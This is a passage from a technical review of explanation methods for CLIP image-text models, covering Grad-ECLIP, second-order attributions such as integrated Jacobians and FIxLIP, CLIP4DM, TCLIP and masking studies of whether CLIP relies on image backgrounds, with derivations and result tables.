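| Patch | Channel sum | Attention score | Softmax weight | Heat with softmax | 0–1 weight | Heat with 0–1 weight |
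|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.56 | 5 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Dog's body | 0.40 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Grass | 0.06 | 8 | 0.950 | 0.057 | 1.0 | 0.06 |

The softmax version is brightest on the grass, while the 0–1 version is brightest on the dog's head. The softmax products are the terms of the linearized score, so in this example the grass contributed about twice as much as the whole dog. The 0–1 version locates the dog better but misrepresents how much each patch contributed. It also gives zero weight to the patch with the lowest similarity, here the dog's body, which stays dark even though its value matches the word well.

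The algorithm, as Cui and Fan reproduce it, also scales the query and the keys to length one before comparing them, which can change how the patches rank. In their example, the query is $(1,0)$ and the keys are $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(1.414,1.414)$. The dot products are 0.8 and 1.414, so the second key gets more weight in CLIP's attention. The cosines are 0.8 and 0.707, so the 0–1 normalization gives the first key a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.

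Zhao and colleagues judged the softmax version from example heatmaps, but they scored a version with no spatial weight at all ($\lambda_i=1$):

| Test | With 0–1 weight | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet deletion (lower is better) | 0.246 | 0.254 |
| ImageNet insertion | 0.384 | 0.372 |
| COCO image retrieval, insertion minus deletion | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| Pointing game | 0.890 | 0.836 |
| Share of heat on the object | 0.600 | 0.441 |
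| Overlap with the object's mask | 0.287 | 0.331 |

The spatial weight mainly removes noise around the object and in the background. It also darkens parts of the object, which explains the lower overlap. The gain on ImageNet is small, and Cui and Fan got the opposite result on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Insertion minus deletion, averaged over their ten steps, was about 0.16 with the weight and 0.21 without it. Their steps were coarser, and they replaced deleted pixels with random values. They describe each step as 10 percent of the pixels, but accuracy after the last insertion step was only about 60 percent, compared with the original 71 percent, so the steps may not have covered the whole picture. It is therefore uncertain whether the weight makes image maps more faithful. Both teams found that it helps for text maps.

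### Text and ResNet versions

CLIP's text encoder takes its embedding from a token that marks the end of the sentence. Grad-ECLIP treats this token like the class token. It holds the image fixed, computes the gradient of the score with respect to the token's attention output, and gives every word a value. For "A dog is playing with frisbee", the brightest words are "dog" and "frisbee", and the image map highlights the dog and the frisbee. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, similarity maps and Grad-CAM have no equivalent for words.

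For a ResNet, Grad-ECLIP uses the attention pooling layer. The derivation fits a ResNet better than it fits a vision transformer, because only a linear layer and the cosine similarity follow the pooling's attention step, so no sum over layers is needed. However, there is less evidence for ResNets, consisting of example heatmaps for ResNet-50.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to an ordinary vision transformer classifier and to BLIP, another model that matches images with text. In a photograph of a tench (a fish), the maps highlighted the fins for BLIP and the body for CLIP. The method can't be applied directly to models such as ALBEF, which mix image and text in further attention layers, because their last attention output isn't close to a linear function of the final embedding.

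### How good the linear approximation is

A first-order approximation normally includes a constant, and Grad-ECLIP's leaves it out. The weighted sum $\sum_c w_c o_c$ therefore has the right slope at the current point but need not equal the score. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows how badly such a sum can fail when the network contains layer normalization. Multiply every input of the normalization by its gradient, and do the same for every output. The two totals are related by

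$$\text{total before}=\left(1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\operatorname{Var}[x]}\right)\times\text{total after}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=0.00001$, only about one part in 100,000 remains. Normalization removes the length of the token, so making the whole token longer changes nothing. Everything that makes up CLIP's final class token therefore gets contributions that nearly cancel. A patch with a heat of 0.2 has not supplied 0.2 of the cosine, and the values are more useful for ranking patches.

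The direction of the channel weights is more reliable. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derives the gradient of layer normalization and finds that it is close to a rescaling, because the other operations hardly change the length of the vector traced backward. The two results are compatible because the component the gradient loses is small but lies along the token itself, which is the direction the total depends on.

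The cosine has a similar effect, which may help Grad-ECLIP avoid background highlighting. Treat the steps between the attention output and the embedding as linear, and let $u_i$ be the vector that patch $i$'s value becomes in the space shared with text. With hats for vectors of length one, the gradient of the cosine gives

$$\sum_c w_c v_{ic}=\frac{u_i\cdot\hat F_T-s\,(u_i\cdot\hat F_I)}{\|F_I\|}$$

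MaskCLIP's map contains only each patch's match with the text. Grad-ECLIP also subtracts the patch's match with the whole image, multiplied by the score $s$. If a patch of sky stores a copy of the image embedding, then $u_i=c\,\hat F_I$ for some number $c$. Both terms equal $cs$, so the patch's value on the map is zero. This is correct for small changes, because adding more of the image embedding to itself doesn't change its angle to the text. The subtraction would remove one kind of bright background patch from the map, though Zhao and colleagues don't test this. It also weakens the patches of a dog that fills the picture, because they resemble the whole image too.

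### The number of layers

The derivation expresses the score as a sum over all layers, so a map that adds more layers should be more complete. Zhao and colleagues tested this on COCO retrieval, where CLIP matches a caption to the right picture or a picture to the right caption. The table gives insertion minus deletion, and higher is better.

| Layers, counting from the last | Image map, finding pictures | Image map, finding captions | Text map, finding pictures | Text map, finding captions |
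|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.051 | −0.006 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.053 |
| 4 | −0.044 | −0.065 | 0.025 | 0.064 |
| 8 | −0.183 | −0.244 | 0.030 | 0.077 |
| 12 | −0.147 | −0.187 | 0.013 | 0.028 |

Grad-ECLIP therefore uses one layer for images and eight for text, though six or ten text layers work almost as well.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline for images to noise and a lack of meaning in the lower layers. That is plausible for the early layers, but the image map already fails with only the last four. Gandelsman and colleagues found that the last four attention layers carry most of the direct effect on CLIP's accuracy, so including them should improve an accurate account of the score. The approximation probably gets worse as more of the network lies between the attention output and the score.

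### One head instead of many

In Grad-ECLIP, Zhao and colleagues change CLIP's forward pass to produce a saliency map. They merge the attention heads of the layer they explain into one, with a single softmax over all channels instead of one per head.

When Zhao and colleagues kept the separate heads, the maps for "dog" and "car" also marked some of the surrounding context. Maps of individual heads highlighted different regions, not always on the named object. Zhao and colleagues infer that the separate softmaxes help CLIP encode context, and they prefer the single head because its map concentrates on the target. That choice makes sense for locating a dog, but it is a serious weakness for explaining the score, because CLIP computes the score with separate heads and using a single head may remove evidence that CLIP used.

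Cui and Fan measured how much the change damages CLIP by running zero-shot classification on 10,000 pictures from ImageNet-V2:

| Model | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 55.90 | 83.39 |
| One head in the last image layer | 2.22 | 5.23 |
| One head in the last text layer | 51.93 | 80.50 |
| One head in the last eight text layers | 31.29 | 57.38 |

CLIP can hardly recognize anything with only one head in the last image layer. In one example, the modified model gave a picture a higher score with the wrong caption (22.53) than with its own (17.50), whereas the original model gave them 16.26 and 35.06, respectively.

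They attribute the good-looking maps to the gradient, which marks where attention would have to go to raise the score. To show this, they froze a single-head model except for its last attention map and adjusted that map to increase the score. As the score rose, the product of attention and gradient changed, but Grad-ECLIP's 0–1 weight stayed the same because it doesn't depend on the adjusted attention. In their interpretation, Grad-ECLIP highlights what the model should attend to.

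They conclude that the method is incorrect, partly because a model that performs badly should have a bad heatmap. That principle is too strong, since even a low score for "dog" may depend mostly on the dog. Grad-ECLIP also does better than most other methods on deletion and insertion tests, which run the altered pictures through the original CLIP. The pixels it ranks highly must therefore matter to the original model, even though the gradients come from a damaged one. But these tests don't show that the missing context was unimportant.

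A fairer version would take the gradient from unmodified CLIP and give each head $h$ its own spatial weight:

$$H_i=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_h\lambda_i^h\sum_{c\in h}w_c v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $c\in h$ runs over the channels of that head. Zhao and colleagues show multi-head maps but give no deletion or insertion scores for them. If the multi-head maps did better, the context around the dog would be part of the correct explanation.

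### Evidence against a match

Like GAME, Grad-ECLIP discards negative evidence. If snow in a photograph reduces the image's similarity to "surfboard", the map is dark over the snow, and a user can't tell that the snow lowered the score.

Negative values are especially useful for captions. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) starts from GAME's product of attention and gradient but keeps the negative gradients. It averages the result over each word's tokens and marks the word as not matching the image if the average falls below a threshold. Grad-ECLIP could also keep its negative values and draw them in a second colour.

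### Adding word maps together

Zhao and colleagues used the maps to study how CLIP handles phrases. In a photograph of several horses, the map for "young horse" highlights all of them, but it highlights the young one more strongly than the map for "horse" does. The map for "white" highlights nothing in the same photograph, and the map for "white horse" is almost the same as the one for "horse".

The Grad-ECLIP paper measures this on 60 COCO images, half with adjective-noun phrases and half with verb-noun phrases. It combines the maps of the two words in three ways and computes the cosine similarity between each combined map and the map of the whole phrase.

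| Combination | Matching adjective + noun | Matching verb + noun | Wrong adjective + noun | Wrong verb + noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.948 | 0.976 |
| Maximum | 0.962 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.971 |
| Product | 0.787 | 0.723 | 0.581 | 0.540 |

Grad-ECLIP concludes that CLIP breaks a phrase into concepts and adds them up, and suggests that this could be the source of CLIP's zero-shot ability. The sum fits best, but only slightly better than the maximum.

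The method also makes additive maps likely. For a fixed image, the gradient of the cosine is a linear function of the normalized text embedding, and the spatial weights don't depend on the text. Before Grad-ECLIP removes negative values, the map for a sum of two text embeddings is therefore exactly the sum of their maps. So the experiment tests whether the embedding of "young horse" is close to a weighted sum of the embeddings of "young" and "horse". It doesn't show that CLIP detects youth and horses separately in the image. All maps of one image also share the same spatial weights, which makes them more alike.

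A comparison of CLIP's scores, without heatmaps, found that a phrase with a wrong adjective or verb usually scored below the noun alone but above the wrong word alone. The adjective or verb's own score predicted the phrase's score fairly well when the word matched the image ($R^2=0.61$), but very poorly when it didn't ($R^2=0.11$).

Another test compared maps for attribute words with object masks in 50 computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The average cosine similarity between map and mask was 0.67 for colours, 0.60 for shapes, 0.58 for materials, 0.46 for sizes and 0.28 for locations. Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change the similarity. CLIP apparently makes little use of relative position.

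The text maps also gave higher values to concrete words. Across the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of COCO captions, human ratings of concreteness accounted for 32 percent of the variation in average word importance. Word frequency was not obviously related to importance, but the frequencies came from a general web text corpus because CLIP's training captions are not public. The importance values also depend on the single-head text encoder, which is much less accurate than the original.

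### The user study

Zhao and colleagues showed 34 people ten images each, with two captions per image, and asked them to guess which caption CLIP would score higher. For five of the images, participants also saw Grad-ECLIP's explanations for both captions. They guessed correctly 67.6 percent of the time without explanations (115 of 170 guesses) and 80.0 percent of the time with them (136 of 170).

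The published result, $t(33)=1.904$, $p=0.032$, is from a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that the explanations make people perform worse, gives a p-value of about 0.066, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The order of the tasks could also explain some of the improvement. All participants did the five images without explanations first, so that the heatmaps couldn't influence those answers. But by the time they reached the other five, they had more practice and had seen more examples of CLIP's scores. Zhao and colleagues balanced which images appeared with explanations, which rules out easier images as the cause but doesn't rule out practice. A control group that did both halves without heatmaps would separate the effect of practice from that of the heatmaps, and a group given another method's maps would show whether any benefit is specific to Grad-ECLIP.

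## Second-order attributions that link caption words to image regions

For the caption "a dog catching a frisbee", Grad-ECLIP makes one heatmap of the image and gives one value to each word. Neither result shows which word goes with which part of the photograph. Suppose one could measure how much each pair of a word and a region adds to the score, and that two networks gave these made-up values:

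| | Dog region | Frisbee region | Total for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, "dog" | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Network A, "frisbee" | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Network B, "dog" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Network B, "frisbee" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In both networks each region's values also add up to 0.2, so the heatmaps and word values are identical, although only network A matches the right word to the right object. A first-order attribution gives only these totals, while a second-order attribution gives the score for each word-region pair.

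A heatmap for the text "dog" alone explains a different score from that of the full caption. CLIP's text encoder mixes information between words, so "dog" contributes something different in a caption than it does by itself.

### Deriving a score for each pair

In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) derive pair scores for any network that compares two separately encoded inputs. They extend integrated gradients, a method that adds up a network's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. With the caption held fixed, ordinary integrated gradients work on CLIP's image input, but they give only the total for each region. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), which uses the extended method to predict where people look, therefore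 goes a little too far in describing the ordinary method as not applicable to CLIP.

Let $a$ be the image's features and $b$ the caption's, and let $g$ and $h$ be the image and text encoders. The score is then $f(a,b)=g(a)\cdot h(b)$. The derivation has four steps.

1. Choose a neutral reference for each input. Moeller and colleagues use a black image, $r_a$, and a sequence of padding tokens, $r_b$, which are placeholders that fill unused positions in a text.
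2. Take the part of the score that needs both real inputs:

$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)=\big(g(a)-g(r_a)\big)\cdot\big(h(b)-h(r_b)\big)$$

3. Divide each change in embedding among the input features. The Jacobian of an encoder is the table of derivatives of every output number with respect to every input number. Averaging it along the straight line from the reference to the input gives the integrated Jacobian:

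$$J^a_{ki}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k\big(r_a+\alpha(a-r_a)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial g_k\big(r_a+\tfrac nN(a-r_a)\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

4. Multiply the two sides together:

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

Each token consists of hundreds of numbers, so summing over them at the end gives one score for each pair of image patch and text token. Equivalently, each patch $p$ has a vector $u_p$, its share of the change in the image embedding, and each text token $t$ has a vector $w_t$, its share of the change in the text embedding. The pair's score is $u_p\cdot w_t$.

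For example, take the caption "a boat on the sea", with made-up vectors of $(0.5,0.1)$ for the boat region, $(0.2,0.4)$ for the sea region, $(0.2,0.1)$ for "boat" and $(-0.1,0.3)$ for "sea":

| | Boat region | Sea region | Total for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "boat" | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| "sea" | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Total for region | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The "boat" row is a heatmap for that word within the caption, and the sea region's column shows which words that region supports.

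### What the scores add up to

The pair scores add up to the expression in step 2, apart from numerical integration error. They add up to CLIP's score only if the other three terms in that expression are near zero, which Moeller and colleagues assume is true for uninformative references.

That assumption is doubtful for CLIP, whose scores for mismatched pairs are often well above zero. In tests by Kazmierczak and colleagues, parts that never occur in the pictured class still got average scores at least three quarters as high as those of visible parts. Suppose a photograph and its caption have a cosine of 0.30, the black image and the caption 0.18, the photograph and the padding 0.16, and the black image and the padding 0.20. The pair scores then add up to 0.30 − 0.18 − 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.16, not the full 0.30. This sum measures how much the score depends on having this photograph together with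 this caption.

The reference also determines what counts as absent. If applied to pixels, the method would give a completely black region a score of zero with every word, because the region would match the reference.

Attributing to the input is possible but takes a lot of computation, so Moeller and colleagues instead apply the method to the second-to-last hidden layer of each encoder, using 50 integration steps. By that layer, a patch token over the sea may already contain information about a boat elsewhere in the image. The class token also enters the layer with information from the whole image, and the method cannot attribute that information's contribution to any patch.

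The computation is large even near the end of the network. An image with 196 patches of 768 numbers and a caption with ten tokens of 512 numbers form about 771 million image-caption pairs of numbers, which the final sum reduces to 1,960 scores, one for each pairing of a patch with a token. Each backward pass gives the derivatives of one output number, so a 512-number embedding and 50 steps require 25,600 backward passes for the image alone, though these can run in batches and cover only the end of the network.

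With a single integration step and references of zero, the method becomes Interaction-CAM, an earlier extension of Grad-CAM to pairs. A single step uses only the gradient at the real input, where layer normalization can make the products of inputs and gradients nearly cancel, as it can in Grad-ECLIP. Integrating over the path preserves the total.

### Tests on captions and boxes

Moeller and colleagues tested whether the scores link words to the right objects, using three datasets that have both captions and bounding boxes. They took about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO, 8,000 from Flickr30k, whose annotators linked phrases to boxes, and 500 from Hard Negative Captions (HNC), which creates captions by filling in simple sentence templates. They kept only objects that were the sole instance of their class in the image and had a box larger than one patch.

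For each object, they drew the heatmap for the caption tokens that name it. The table gives pointing-game accuracy and the median share of positive heat inside the object's box, both in percent, for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on COCO.

| Method | Share of heat in the box | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of final text and patch tokens | 18.1 | 21.4 |
| The same at the second-last hidden layer | 29.8 | 38.1 |
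| InteractionLIME | 27.9 | 34.9 |
| Interaction-CAM | 38.6 | 54.6 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 72.3 | 79.0 |

InteractionLIME fits a simple model to CLIP's scores on 1,000 partly masked copies of the image and caption. It worked well for words but poorly for patches, perhaps because 1,000 samples are too few for about 200 patches.

Moeller and colleagues also deleted patches in the order each method ranked them, with the caption unchanged, and measured the area under the curve of CLIP's score, where lower is better. The area was 16.33 for integrated Jacobians, 20.47 for random deletion and 23.97 for the similarity of final tokens. Final-token similarity did worse than random, so the patches it ranked highest mattered less to CLIP's score than average. This is consistent with the raw similarity map highlighting the background.

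#### Models and fine-tuning

OpenAI's CLIP linked words to boxes better than open versions trained on other data. All the networks in this table use ViT-B/16, and the figures are for COCO. "Tuned" means Moeller and colleagues trained the network for five more epochs on COCO's images and captions with the usual contrastive loss, without boxes.

| Original training data | Share in box | Share in box, tuned | Pointing game | Pointing game, tuned |
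|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72.3 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 82.9 |
| LAION | 49.4 | 71.1 | 63.3 | 83.2 |
| DFN | 46.5 | 71.4 | 54.3 | 74.6 |
| MetaCLIP | 44.2 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 77.1 |
| CommonPool | 43.0 | 57.7 | 58.8 | 67.1 |
| DataComp | 38.5 | 72.4 | 56.0 | 75.1 |

The researchers conclude that CLIP models don't generalize well outside their original training domain and need explicit exposure to some kinds of objects. Caption style may also matter. COCO captions plainly name what is visible, while web captions often don't, so training on COCO rewards a closer match between words and objects. Tuning on Flickr30k also produced large gains, raising the LAION model's share of heat in the box from 38.2 to 54.6 percent.

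In the untuned LAION model, the average share of heat inside the object's box ranged from 92 percent for sheep to 7 percent for snowboards. The share was also high for bears and elephants, and low for cell phones and baseball bats. Size probably explains part of this difference, since a uniform heatmap would put more of its heat in a sheep's larger box than in a phone's. But size can't explain why tuning helped, because the boxes stayed the same. In one example, the original model gave the surfboard a negative score for the word "surfboard", and the tuned model identified it clearly.

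#### Negative scores and mistakes

Pair scores can also be negative. Moeller and colleagues selected COCO images whose captions mention at least two different objects in the image. The score between an object and its own name was positive in 97.1 percent of cases, while the score between an object and the other object's name was negative in 65.6 percent. Tuning on COCO raised the share of negative scores for these mismatched pairs to 70.1 percent.

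They take this as evidence that CLIP penalizes mismatches. Normalization alone could produce some of the negative scores, because an embedding of fixed length that turns toward "cat" must turn away from other directions. Replacing a word in the caption is a more direct test. When the researchers swapped one object's name for a plausible wrong one in 100 COCO captions, CLIP's score fell in 95.2 percent of cases, and so did the score between the changed word and the object's box. On HNC, the figures were 89.1 and 74.1 percent.

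Moeller and colleagues then categorized about 200 failures for each of three models, counting an object as a failure if less than 20 percent of the heat fell inside its bounding box. About half came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields. The rest involved heat spreading just past the box, partly hidden objects, objects that CLIP misidentified, and unusual scenes. In a milder case, the heatmap for an object in a tennis photograph extended over the court. They suggest that the contrastive loss does too little to make CLIP separate things that nearly always occur together.

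### Interaction scores from masked inputs

A different way to get pair scores is to hide parts of the image and caption and watch CLIP's score. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, do this with a tool from game theory, which treats patches and words as players who jointly produce a result. Let $\nu(M)$ be CLIP's score when only the patches and words in the set $M$ are visible. Their method, FIxLIP, approximates it by

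$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

Here $e_0$ is the fitted score with everything hidden, $e_i$ is the effect of a patch or word alone, and $e_{ij}$ is the extra effect of two of them together. The method picks the values that minimize the average squared error over random masks, in which each patch or word stays visible with probability $p$. A high $p$ gives more weight to nearly complete inputs, and a low $p$ to sparse ones, which look less like CLIP's training data.

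In a case with just one patch and one word, suppose the score is 0.10 with both hidden, 0.12 with the patch alone, 0.13 with the word alone and 0.30 with both. Then $e_0=0.10$, the separate effects are 0.02 and 0.03, and the interaction is

$$e_{ij}=0.30-0.12-0.13+0.10=0.15$$

Moeller and colleagues start from this same combination of four scores. They apply it once, to the whole image and caption, and divide the result using derivatives. FIxLIP applies it to individual pairs and averages over which other parts of the image and caption are visible.

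It also measures interactions within the image or within the caption. Suppose either of two patches on a dog's face raises the score from 0.15 to 0.28, and both together raise it to 0.30. Their interaction is 0.30 − 0.28 − 0.28 + 0.15 = −0.11, so the patches are largely redundant. A table of only word-region pairs would omit this interaction.

An ordinary heatmap is still available by adding up the interactions:

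$$\text{value of patch or word } i=e_i+p\sum_{j\neq i}e_{ij}$$

The number of masks is the main difficulty, but CLIP's separate encoders make it manageable. Encoding 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions is enough to produce a million scores, because every image can be compared with every caption. Baniecki and colleagues used about two million scores per explanation. Their sampling made the full calculation about five times faster than sampling each pair separately. With 196 patches and 30 text tokens there are 25,425 interactions, so for larger models they first select the 72 most important tokens or measure only interactions between words and patches.

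### Where the two methods disagree

Baniecki and colleagues put four ImageNet photographs into one image and wrote a text naming one to four of the pictured objects. They measured the share of total interaction strength that had the right sign, which is positive between a name and its own photograph and negative elsewhere. Random scores get 0.25. The table shows results for ViT-B/32.

| Method | One name | Two names | Four names |
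|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p=0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Grad-ECLIP and GAME produce one map for the whole text, which loses the information needed to match four names to four photographs. This doesn't show that the maps are wrong. With one name, where a single map is enough, Grad-ECLIP came close to integrated Jacobians.

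FIxLIP did better than integrated Jacobians on deletion and insertion tests that hide both patches and words. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because integrated Jacobians leave out the separate effects of individual patches and words, as well as interactions between patches and between words. Moeller and colleagues had argued that CLIP's score depends only on interactions between image and text, because every term in the dot product multiplies a number from the image embedding by a number from the text embedding.

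Both arguments can be right. The dot product has no separate effects when a neutral caption gives a zero embedding, but CLIP's neutral caption gives a nonzero one, so a patch can change the score even with every word hidden. Step 2 of the derivation subtracts this effect. The tests also suit different methods. FIxLIP chooses its values to predict scores on masked inputs, so it should do well when a test masks inputs. Moeller and colleagues kept one input complete while deleting from the other, and integrated Jacobians ranked patches better than every other method in their comparison.

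The published code for integrated Jacobians ran out of memory on ViT-B/16 when captions had more than 24 tokens. FIxLIP needs only the model's scores, so Baniecki and colleagues could also apply it to SigLIP-2, a more recent image-text model. But its results depend on how CLIP's scores change when patches are blanked out, and it needs far more computation than a gradient heatmap.

### Negative words in CLIP4DM

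Many applications only need to identify the words that don't fit the image. CLIP4DM, the method in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, finds them using the negative values that GAME discards. It averages the layers instead of multiplying them, because the product of two negative values is positive. It uses only the last three layers of the text encoder.

The FOIL test uses COCO captions in which one noun is wrong, such as "bicycle" instead of "car". CLIP4DM identified the wrong noun in 73.2 percent of cases with ViT-B/32 and 83.6 percent with the larger ViT-H/14. ALOHa, which combines several other models and uses human reference captions, scored 40.0 percent. On a related test with a wider range of objects, CLIP4DM with ViT-H/14 scored 71.6 percent, compared with 56.6 percent for a method that deletes each word in turn and chooses the one whose removal raises CLIP's score most.

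The method is less reliable for words other than nouns. On AI-generated images with human-marked errors, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.393 for nouns, 0.258 for adjectives and 0.132 for numbers. It also has trouble with small objects and with backgrounds such as a "wooden floor".

CLIP4DM gives one value per word, so it is a first-order method despite its negative values. If "cat" has a score of 0.15 with a cat and −0.05 with a dog in the same photograph, the total of 0.10 correctly shows that the word fits, but not that the dog lowered the score. For a wrong word, the total likewise can't show which region caused the mismatch.

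### Word maps from final tokens

Khan and Lee (2026), in *What does CLIP see per token?*, propose a map for each word that takes much less compute and needs no gradients. Their method, TCLIP, passes the final text and patch tokens through CLIP's projections and computes the cosine similarity between each text token and each patch token. It repeats this on 25 shifted copies of the image, combines the maps, and darkens patches whose values fall below a threshold.

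With ViT-B/32, TCLIP reached 19.1 percent box accuracy on COCO, compared with about 13 percent for GAME and gScoreCAM on the same network. However, gScoreCAM does better than TCLIP with a larger ResNet. On ImageNet-S, TCLIP had a pointing-game score of 0.775 and a mask IoU of 0.382, compared with 0.575 and 0.347 for CLIP Surgery.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Moeller and colleagues, whose weakest baseline also compares final text tokens with final patch tokens but hit the object only 21.4 percent of the time. Shifting the image can reduce noise, but the threshold keeps the order of the bright patches and can't correct an inverted map. The studies used different networks, datasets and texts, and details such as the final normalization may differ too. Running both versions on the same images would show which of these differences matter.

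CLIP's score doesn't use the final patch tokens, or any final text token except the one that marks the end, so Khan and Lee are wrong to describe their table of cosines as a decomposition of that score. They report no deletion test. Their maps for abstract words need particular care. TCLIP highlights empty areas for "minimalist", which they interpret as CLIP linking minimalism with sparseness, but a method that tends to highlight plain background would do the same for many other words.

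### Which word a background region supports

Pair scores can show whether a background region is bright because the caption mentions it or because it supports the word for another object. In the boat example, the sea region's total was 0.18, twice the boat region's 0.09, so a heatmap for the whole caption would be brightest on the sea. Of that 0.18, 0.10 came from the word "sea", which describes the region correctly, and 0.08 came from "boat". A localization test based on a box around the boat would count all 0.18 against the heatmap.

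This distinction requires a caption that mentions the background. If the caption is just "boat", any contribution from the sea region has to be attributed to that word. Adding "on the sea" would mean the contribution could be attributed to "sea" instead, but it would also change the score and how CLIP encodes "boat".

A pair score can also expose a questionable match that would look correct in an object heatmap. In one image that Baniecki and colleagues examined, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch containing the written word "dollar". They describe this as a case where CLIP could be right for the wrong reasons.

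When an attribution positively links the sea to "boat", CLIP may have learned that boats appear on water, or the sea's tokens may have absorbed information about this boat before the second-last layer. FIxLIP hides patches at the input, so a visible patch of sea can't carry information from a hidden boat. If the interaction between the sea and "boat" stays positive in masks that hide the boat, that is evidence that CLIP uses the water itself. The published interactions average over masks with and without the boat, so one would have to compute this separately.

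## Masking experiments on whether CLIP relies on the background

A heatmap for "boat" that highlights the sea is correct if CLIP uses the sea to recognize boats. Researchers can test whether it does without a heatmap, by comparing CLIP's results on photographs of the same kind of object against different backgrounds or, more directly, by hiding the background and running CLIP again.

### CounterAnimal

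The best-known comparison uses CounterAnimal (CounterAnimals in some papers), the set of animal photographs on which removing CLIP's location heads lowered accuracy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built it in four steps:

1. Collect 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife observations.
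2. Remove by hand any that are mislabelled or damaged, or that show the animal poorly.
3. Label the background of each photograph, for example as snow, grass or water.
4. Classify the photographs with one CLIP network, a ViT-B/32 trained on the LAION-400M dataset. Keep the animals whose accuracy varies by more than 5 percent between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy becomes the "easy" group and the one with the lowest becomes the "hard" group.

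This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The network in step 4 recognized 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow and 70.9 percent on grass. Its accuracy fell by 7.8 to 67.7 points from the easy to the hard photographs, depending on the animal. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent for some of the 21 networks the researchers tested.

| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap |
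|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (chose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |

Every network did worse on the hard group. Wang and colleagues infer that CLIP models in general have learned to rely on backgrounds. Larger networks and more carefully filtered training data reduced the gap, but more data alone did not. Ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet were less affected, so the researchers also conclude that CLIP isn't always the more robust kind of model. *SwordBench*, a benchmark from May 2026, still treats the drop as evidence that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background.

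The weak point is step 4, which sorts the photographs by CLIP's accuracy, so any other difference between the two groups of photographs can contribute to the gap. Flamingos are in water in the easy group and against the sky in the hard group, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that their different poses may explain the errors. The selection also exaggerates the gap for the network used to make it, which is 30.2 points, compared with 22 to 24 for the three other ViT-B/32 networks. It may also partly explain why ImageNet classifiers do better, since their mistakes weren't used to choose the groups.

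### Removing the background

If the background alone causes the gap, hiding it should make the gap disappear. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* They used a segmentation network to pick out one object, painted everything else grey, and cropped and enlarged the result. For ViT-L/14, the gap between the two groups fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. Since more than half of the gap remained with no background visible, the researchers conclude that it is partly due to the hard photographs being harder for reasons other than their backgrounds.

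The other 6.5 points are probably an upper estimate of the background's share, because cropping also makes every animal larger. AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the object's mask as an extra input, reduced the gap less, from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is a weaker test because the background stays in the picture.

The segmentation network produces several masks per picture, and Rubinstein and colleagues kept the one that led to the highest probability for the correct label. Using the correct label to choose the mask can inflate accuracy after masking. When they instead chose the mask that led to the most confident prediction from a group of CLIP models, the gap was almost the same, at 8.8 points.

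Background removal helped much more on some other datasets. On the part of ImageNet-D that tests unusual backgrounds, it raised accuracy from 17.6 to 68.0 percent with the correct label and to 60.4 percent without it. On ImageNet-9, which mixes objects and backgrounds, it raised accuracy from 91.9 to 95.2 percent with the correct label but lowered it to 88.6 percent without the label.

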